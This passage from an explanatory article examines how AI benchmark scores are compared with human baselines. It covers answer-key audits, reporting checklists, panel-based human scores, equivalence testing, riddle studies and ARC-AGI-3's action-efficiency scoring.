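A person who scores 81% on this test is 9 points below the ceiling of 90%. A test taker who was always right could match the key on at most 190 of the 200 puzzles, even with perfect luck on the disputed ones. A model that scores 96% has matched it on 192, so it must have given at least two of the wrong answers in the key. It may have seen the answers in training.

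Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items, using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory describes how the chance of getting an item right changes with ability. In their version, the chance that a test taker of ability θ matches the key is

*c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. The lowest level of the curve is *c*, which allows for guessing, and *d* is the ceiling, the chance that even an extremely strong test taker matches the key. On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1. If stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel therefore flagged the items for which a ceiling of 0 fitted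 the answers better than a ceiling of 1.

One audit flagged 874 of the 19,164 benchmark items it could analyze. About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that roughly 1,250 items (6% to 7%) had such answers, and that the audit's method missed about two in five of them.

The benchmarks copied some of the errors from older datasets, and automatic rules for building items introduced others. In one case, the answer marked as better for a question about business etiquette in Japan is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

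These estimates have limitations. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to identify wrong keys by combining the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake shared by those models could make a correct key look wrong. For this check, they also assumed that all the GPQA keys were right. Four of the seven benchmarks test how well models judge other models' responses, a task in which the right judgment is often unclear, so keys for mathematics or logic may contain fewer disputed answers.

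The audit also found a suspicious score for Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate AI responses. It agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

Some items have no right answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found such questions in a test of medical calculations. One question called for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. A doctor who refused to do the calculation would have been right but received no credit. The paper proposes making "not available" the official answer to such questions and telling models that this response is sometimes correct. Human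 participants would need the same instruction. Doctors agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed, which is encouraging, but seven is a very small sample.

### What reports should include

Cowley and colleagues propose that researchers comparing people with models should allow for differences in how the two work, match the items that both receive, and follow good practice in psychology, such as running a pilot and reporting how much people vary.

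Their demonstration shows why a single average can be misleading. They had 134 Mechanical Turk workers learn to recognize unfamiliar computer-generated objects. On hard items, people got 72% right for types of object they had seen five times and 70% for types they had seen once. An image model, now old, scored 80% on the first group and 37% on the second.

They advise considering whether to remove items so difficult or frustrating that participants might give up. Removing them would keep people engaged, but it would also raise the human score, which could bias the baseline.

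*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, turns similar principles into a checklist for AI developers, with a minimum and a fuller level for each requirement. The checklist assesses how clearly a report describes a test, not the quality of the test itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that much of it would also suit other subjects.

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
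|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including the field of any experts | How the study recruited them, and any likely source of bias |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and any problems such as poor motivation |
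| No human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details supporting the reason, and the main uncertainties in the alternative comparison |

Developers must report differences such as giving people only a sample of the questions or scoring them only on questions in their own field. They must include all this in their own report even if someone else collected the human scores. They can skip the baseline if, for example, testing people would be illegal or models are already far better than experts.

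Developers may have different incentives in safety reports than in marketing. A weak human baseline makes a model look more capable, which helps sell it but could make it seem more dangerous in a safety report. According to the standard, poorly motivated participants could lead readers to overestimate a model's risk.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which they had helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven.

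All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for this test. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Gemini's results on six tests and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three and possibly level with them on the other three.

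But they disclose a flaw in that comparison for the virology test. The experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% in the easier format and 44% when the test's creators used the harder one. The older o1 fell from 59% to 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole drop, but a difference of 15 to 24 points could easily change whether Gemini or the experts appear to be ahead.

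Three reports from one season say little about current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, identified 22 recurring concerns in 257 papers on testing language systems. They found that most of these are missing from the checklists that researchers complete when they submit papers to two major venues. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist addresses eight, and the checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS addresses six.

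Both include questions about the instructions and pay that human participants received. Neither specifically covers whether the answer key is valid, whether the test measures the intended ability, or whether a leaderboard supports the claims people base on it, though a general question about limitations might prompt researchers to discuss these problems. Dhar and colleagues offer a supplementary checklist covering them, but intend it as an aid to reflection rather than a requirement.

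## When a model's score counts as near human level

Even with a sound answer key and matched conditions, researchers have to decide which human score to compare a model's score with, and how close the two must be for the model's to count as near human level. They then have to check whether their data are precise enough to support the claim.

### How a panel can solve items that most people fail

Suppose ten people attempt every item on a test, and each has a 30% chance of solving each item. The chance that nobody solves a given item is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance that exactly one person solves it is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 12%. That leaves about an 85% chance that at least two people solve it.

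| Human score | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Average person | 30% |
| Items that more than half of the panel solves | 5% |
| Items that at least two people solve | 85% |
| Items that at least one person solves (any-solver score) | 97% |

A model that scores 60% on this test does twice as well as the average person, but falls 25 points below a "human" score that counts the items two people solved. Both human scores come from the same ten people's answers. Such differences in scoring method partly explain why FrontierMath's competing baselines differ.

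Panel size matters as much as the panel's ability. The two-solver score would be 47% with five people and 99% with 20, although the average person would still score 30%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. A task that 30% of people can solve has an 85% chance of passing the two-solver rule with ten testers, but only a 9% chance with two. The rule was therefore much stricter for tasks that fewer people attempted.

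Inflation also depends on whether people fail the same items. If everyone solved the same 30% of the items and no others, every score in the table would be 30%. The two people who tested ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98% and failed different tasks, so pooling their answers gave 100%, only two points above the better score. The listed human score of 100% is much further from what one person can do on ARC-AGI-2, where estimates of the average person's score on the semi-private tasks run from about 53% to 66%.

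A model's score would rise in the same way if every item it solved at least twice in ten runs counted as correct. The model would probably gain less than the panel, because its ten runs are likely to fail on the same items more often than ten different people would.

### Uncertainty from people and from items

The average is usually the right human score for a claim about typical ability, but a study only estimates it. Suppose 12 people average 78% on a 60-item test, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a model scores 80% on the same items. The model seems about as good as people, or slightly better.

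The human average depends on which 12 people took part. Its standard error, or typical sampling error, is the standard deviation of 12 points divided by the square root of the number of people, or 12 ÷ √12 = 3.46 points. With 12 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 70% to 86%. If researchers repeated the study many times with new people, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average.

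The model's score has its own uncertainty because the 60 items are only some of the items the test could have included. The standard error of 80% on 60 items is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or 5.16 percentage points. Rerunning the model on the same items would show how much its answers vary, but not how it would do on different items.

If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.46² + 5.16²), or 6.22 points. The model leads by 2 points, and the 90% interval for its lead (1.645 standard errors either way) runs from about -8 to +12 points. The data are compatible with the model being clearly worse than people or clearly better.

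A comparison of people and the model on only these 60 items can leave out the uncertainty from items. The 90% interval then runs from about -4 to +8 points. This calculation is legitimate, but it supports a narrower claim than "human-level reasoning", which most readers will assume covers similar problems too.

### Testing for equivalence

The model in this example scores well inside the human interval of 70% to 86%, and an ordinary significance test would find no difference between it and people. Neither result shows that they are equal, because a small enough study will hardly ever find a difference. Testing fewer people also tends to widen the human interval, which makes it easier to claim that a model falls within it. With four people instead of 12, and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 59% to 97%, and would include both a model that scored 60% and one that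 scored 95%.

An equivalence test requires researchers to show that any difference between the model's score and people's scores is small. They first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. With a margin of 5 points, they can claim equivalence only if they can reject both the possibility that the model is at least 5 points worse than people and the possibility that it is at least 5 points better.

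In the example, they can reject neither. If the model were really 5 points worse than people, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 13% of the time. If it were really 5 points better, a result at least this unfavorable would occur about 31% of the time. Both figures would have to be below 5%. A quicker version of the test checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between -5 and +5. The interval here, -8 to +12, does not. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% chance of error at each end.

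To claim that a model is "at least as good as people", researchers need to check only the lower end. They would have to show that the model is less than 5 points worse, using a non-inferiority test. The example fails this test too, because -8 is below -5.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that wanted to announce a human-level model could widen the margin until the model passed. With a margin of 15 points, for example, the same data would show equivalence. A sensible margin depends on how the score will be used. Five points on this test is three items, which hardly matters for a general comparison of reasoning but could matter a lot if the items were safety checks.

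Showing that a model and people score within a small margin of each other takes a large study. For a 90% interval to fit within 5 points either way, the standard error can be at most about 3 points, even if the two scores are identical. The 12 people alone contribute 3.46 points and the 60 items alone contribute 5.16, so the study would need more of both. If the human spread and the scores, which differ by 2 points, stayed the same, it would take roughly 100 people and 850 items to show equivalence. Few of the baselines in the earlier sections are close to that size, so most could detect a large gap between people and a model but could not show that the two are equivalent.

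### Comparing people and models item by item

Treating the two samples as independent ignores that people and the model answered the same items. If the 60 items happen to be hard, they may lower both scores, and some of that effect cancels out in the difference. To account for this, researchers pair the results by item, subtracting the share of people who solved each item from the model's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The average of these differences is the model's lead, and their spread shows how uncertain that lead is.

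Suppose people succeed in 95% of their attempts at 30 easy items and 61% of their attempts at 30 hard ones, which again gives an average of 78%. Model A scores 80% by solving all the easy items and 18 of the hard ones. Model B also scores 80%, but it solves 18 of the easy items and all the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items solved | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Hard items solved | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
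| Lead over people | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error from items | 4.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 90% interval, including uncertainty from people | -7 to +11 | -10 to +14 |

Model A and people tend to miss the same items, so pairing their results by item makes Model A's interval slightly narrower than the -8 to +12 from the independent calculation. Model B's interval is wider because its lead depends heavily on how many items of each kind the test contains. Neither model passes the equivalence test, but the item results are still useful for choosing between them because they show that Model B fails 40% of the problems that almost everyone can solve.

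Pairing requires people's and models' results on each of the same items, not just the averages, which is another reason to publish individual answers.

### GPT-5 and the Japanese riddles

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, tested people and AI models on Japanese children's riddles, which rely on puns, on reading numbers as words, or on taking written characters apart. In an online survey, 126 people each answered 20 riddles from a set of 120, averaging 52.9% (95% interval 46.6% to 59.2%). On the full set, ordinary models averaged 7.6% and reasoning models 17.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored far higher than the other models, within the human interval.

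Mizumoto and colleagues declined to call GPT-5 equivalent to people because they had not formally compared individual models with the human sample. They were right to be cautious, because by the independent calculation, the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 9 points either way. That is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points, even if GPT-5 had scored exactly 52.9%.

Another problem is that the human scores had two peaks, at 0 and 20 out of 20, so a model with an average score would resemble neither of the two largest groups. The interval from 46.6% to 59.2% describes how precisely the study measured the average, not the range in which most people score. With 126 people, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 36 points, three times the spread in the earlier example.

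The two peaks could mean that people either know how such riddles work or don't. Mizumoto and colleagues think the pattern fits earlier research on insight, in which solutions tend to come suddenly. Some of the zeros could come from people who gave up, and some of the perfect scores from people who looked up the answers, which were one click away from the riddles on a public website. Chatbots are a less likely explanation for the perfect scores, since even the best model tested solved only about half of the riddles.

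GPT-5 is an old model now, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. But the same misreading could happen with any test on which people's scores vary widely. On such tests, the percentage of people a model outperforms is more informative than its distance from the human average.

Models and people with similar scores may also fail in different ways. Mizumoto and colleagues found cases in the written reasoning of four other models where the model reached the right answer but went on to give a wrong one. These cases ranged from 5% of wrong answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to 39% for Grok 4. The researchers consider such failures relatively rare in people, although they did not record people's reasoning in this study.

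### Equal totals from opposite strengths

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found an unusually clear case of similar total scores coming from very different answers. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

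The study tested nine models on all 60 items, ten times each. It also tested 100 people from Princeton University's participant pool, who came to a quiet room on campus and wrote their answers on paper. Each person answered three original riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
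| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |
| Models' lead | +34 points | -30 points | +2 points |

The overall scores are 2 points apart, but the models were far ahead on the original riddles and almost as far behind on the altered ones, where they often answered as if the original trick were still there. The near tie depends on the test being half original and half altered. The models would have led by about 18 points if three-quarters of the riddles had been original, and trailed by about 14 if a quarter had been. An equivalence test on the total score could therefore succeed even if people and models differed on both kinds of riddle. Researchers who expect such differences should set a margin for each kind separately.

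Fascendini and colleagues analyzed the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × altered + *b*₂ × model + *b*₃ × altered × model + *u* + *v*.

Here "altered" is 1 for an altered riddle and 0 for an original, and "model" is 1 for an AI model and 0 for a person. The term *u* adjusts for each pair of riddles, since some pairs are harder, and *v* adjusts for each person or model, since some are better at riddles. These two adjustments are the random effects that give the method its name. Without them, the analysis would treat the 5,313 usable answers from models as independent evidence, even though they came from nine models answering the same 30 pairs repeatedly.

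The important coefficient is the interaction, *b*₃, which measures whether removing the trick affects people and models differently. The estimate was -3.85, so the factor by which removing the trick changed the odds of success was about 47 times as large for people as for models (e³·⁸⁵ ≈ 47). The percentages in the table give a ratio of only about 22, but they pool easy and hard riddles, which tends to make such ratios smaller. The regression compares answers within the same pair of riddles and the same person or model.

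The regression allows some pairs to be harder than others but assumes that removing the trick has the same effect on every pair. This probably makes the result look more certain than it is. A more flexible analysis would be unlikely to remove the effect, though, because it is large and appears in all nine models.

The 34-point lead on the original riddles compares people seeing a riddle for the first time with models that had probably seen many of the riddles in training. The researchers excluded eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but they applied no such exclusion to the models. When given the first 40% of each riddle, models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and models that recalled more also scored higher on the originals.

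The human score also depended on how answers were marked. The main analysis accepted any logically valid answer. Under the stricter rule that the researchers had planned in advance, people's score on the original riddles falls from 50.5% to 36.7%, and their average across both kinds of riddle falls to about 57%. The opposite patterns hold under both rules, but the totals may not be nearly tied under the stricter one.

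An average of nine models also doesn't describe any one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% overall and usually recognized when a riddle had no trick, while DeepSeek V3.1 got 58.5%. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, and several companies have since released stronger ones, so the study is better evidence that a total score can mislead than of what current models can do.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

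Most of the benchmarks so far count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency, using people's action counts as the standard. An action is a key press or click that the model submits to the game, so reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions.

The ARC Prize Foundation sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. If five people finished a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30. If the person who took 60 actions had not finished, the baseline would still be 30, the higher of the middle counts 22 and 30.

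The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the baseline action count to the model's action count. A model that matches the baseline gets 100%, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The table shows the score calculation for a made-up game with six levels.

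| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Ratio squared | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 13.5 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 13.5 ÷ 21, or 64.3%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Here that share is 15 ÷ 21, or 71.4%, so the limit doesn't lower the score. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

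Levels 3 and 4 show the cap on level scores, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes inconsistently. The text gives a maximum of 115%, but the printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives a maximum of 132%. Under that formula, the game in the table would score 70.0% instead of 64.3%. The printed formula appears to be a mistake, because ARC Prize's current documentation squares the ratio first and then caps the level score at 1.15. The formula also sets the number of levels at five, although every game has at least six.

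The choice to square the ratio is more debatable. The foundation argues that a model that needs twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit. momom2 objects that this makes the score informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance. The objection has some merit. A model that finishes every level of a six-level game with three times the baseline number of actions scores 11%. One that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 14%. Their scores are almost the same, although only the first has learned the whole game.

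The action limit makes this problem worse. At launch, the foundation stopped a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a model that needed that many actions would score at most 4% on the level. But levels are played in order, so a model stopped on level 3 cannot score on levels 4 to 6, which carry more weight.

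Completion and efficiency are easier to interpret separately. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports both for SARBLOH, an AI agent that scored 59.4% overall and completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, or about 52% of all 183 levels.

### From the second-best player to the median

The foundation originally set a tougher standard. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players, chosen over the best to avoid relying on an exceptional run. The foundation switched to the median on April 14, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The same update raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%.

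ARC Prize Foundation gives two reasons for changing the scoring. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach however well someone played afterwards, so a baseline set by a very fast player partly rewarded luck. Second, under the old cap, a player who was far ahead of the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. Both are good reasons, although changing the scoring after publishing results makes early scores harder to compare with later ones.

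The foundation estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. In the example with five finishers, the second-best player took 22 actions and the median player took 30. A model that took 30 actions would have scored 54% under the old rule and now scores 100%. The average effect was probably small because most models at the time finished few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero under either rule. The choice of baseline has a much larger effect on the score of a model that finishes nearly every level.

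With the new cap, a model can also now score 100% without matching the median human baseline on every level, although the ARC Prize Foundation says that such a score requires this. In a six-level game, a model that scores the maximum of 115% on each of the first five levels can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%.

"Median player" also needs qualifying, because the median covers only people who finished the level. In the public game bp35, 14 people played, six completed level 8, and two completed level 9, so the baseline for level 9 is the slower of those two people. The median of all 14 players would be someone who never finished that level. The same is true of the last level in the 15 public games that most players failed to finish.

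Taking the median only among people who finish makes the baseline stricter than its name suggests. People who reach the end of a hard game are probably better at it than those who got stuck, so a model that matches the median finisher has done better than the median participant. The comparison group also narrows during a game, from nearly everyone on the first level to a select few on the last, so the baselines for the last levels, which carry the most weight, come from the fewest people.

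### GPT-6 Astra and 96% of levels

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with OpenAI's own memory features. In that run, Astra scored 98.6% and used about 52% fewer actions per level on average.

The 96% covers only levels that Astra completed. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so Astra's score of 98.6% means that it left at most 1.4% of the levels unfinished by weight. Counting those as losses would lower the 96% to about 95% at worst. The same correction lowered SARBLOH's figure by 14 points because SARBLOH failed more than a fifth of the levels.

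The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than people who also succeed at them. The lead is too large and consistent for noise in the individual baselines to explain. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but by action count Astra did better than parity.

But a model can beat the median on 96% of levels without beating 96% of people. A model that used one fewer action than the median finisher on every level would still lose to almost half of the finishers on each. Astra's lead was usually much larger than one action, so it probably beat most finishers. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare it with each person's full run. The foundation has published such runs for the public games, but its official scores come from the private ones.

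Using fewer actions also doesn't mean thinking less or taking less time, since a model can reason at length before each move without losing points. Human participants had limited time and earned the same $5 for solving a game whether they took 100 actions or 500. Pressing a key to see what happens is often the quickest way for them to learn. People might use fewer actions if each one cost them money, as in the KUMO study, but the ARC-AGI-3 study did not test this, so its human baseline doesn't show how few actions people could manage.

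The games also limit the claim because, as ARC Prize points out, they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

Newer models' scores are even harder to compare with people's. ARC Prize lists both GPT-6.2 and people at 100.00%, but the human figure comes from the two-solver rule, while GPT-6.2's means that it finished every level and, on balance, used no more actions than the median finisher.
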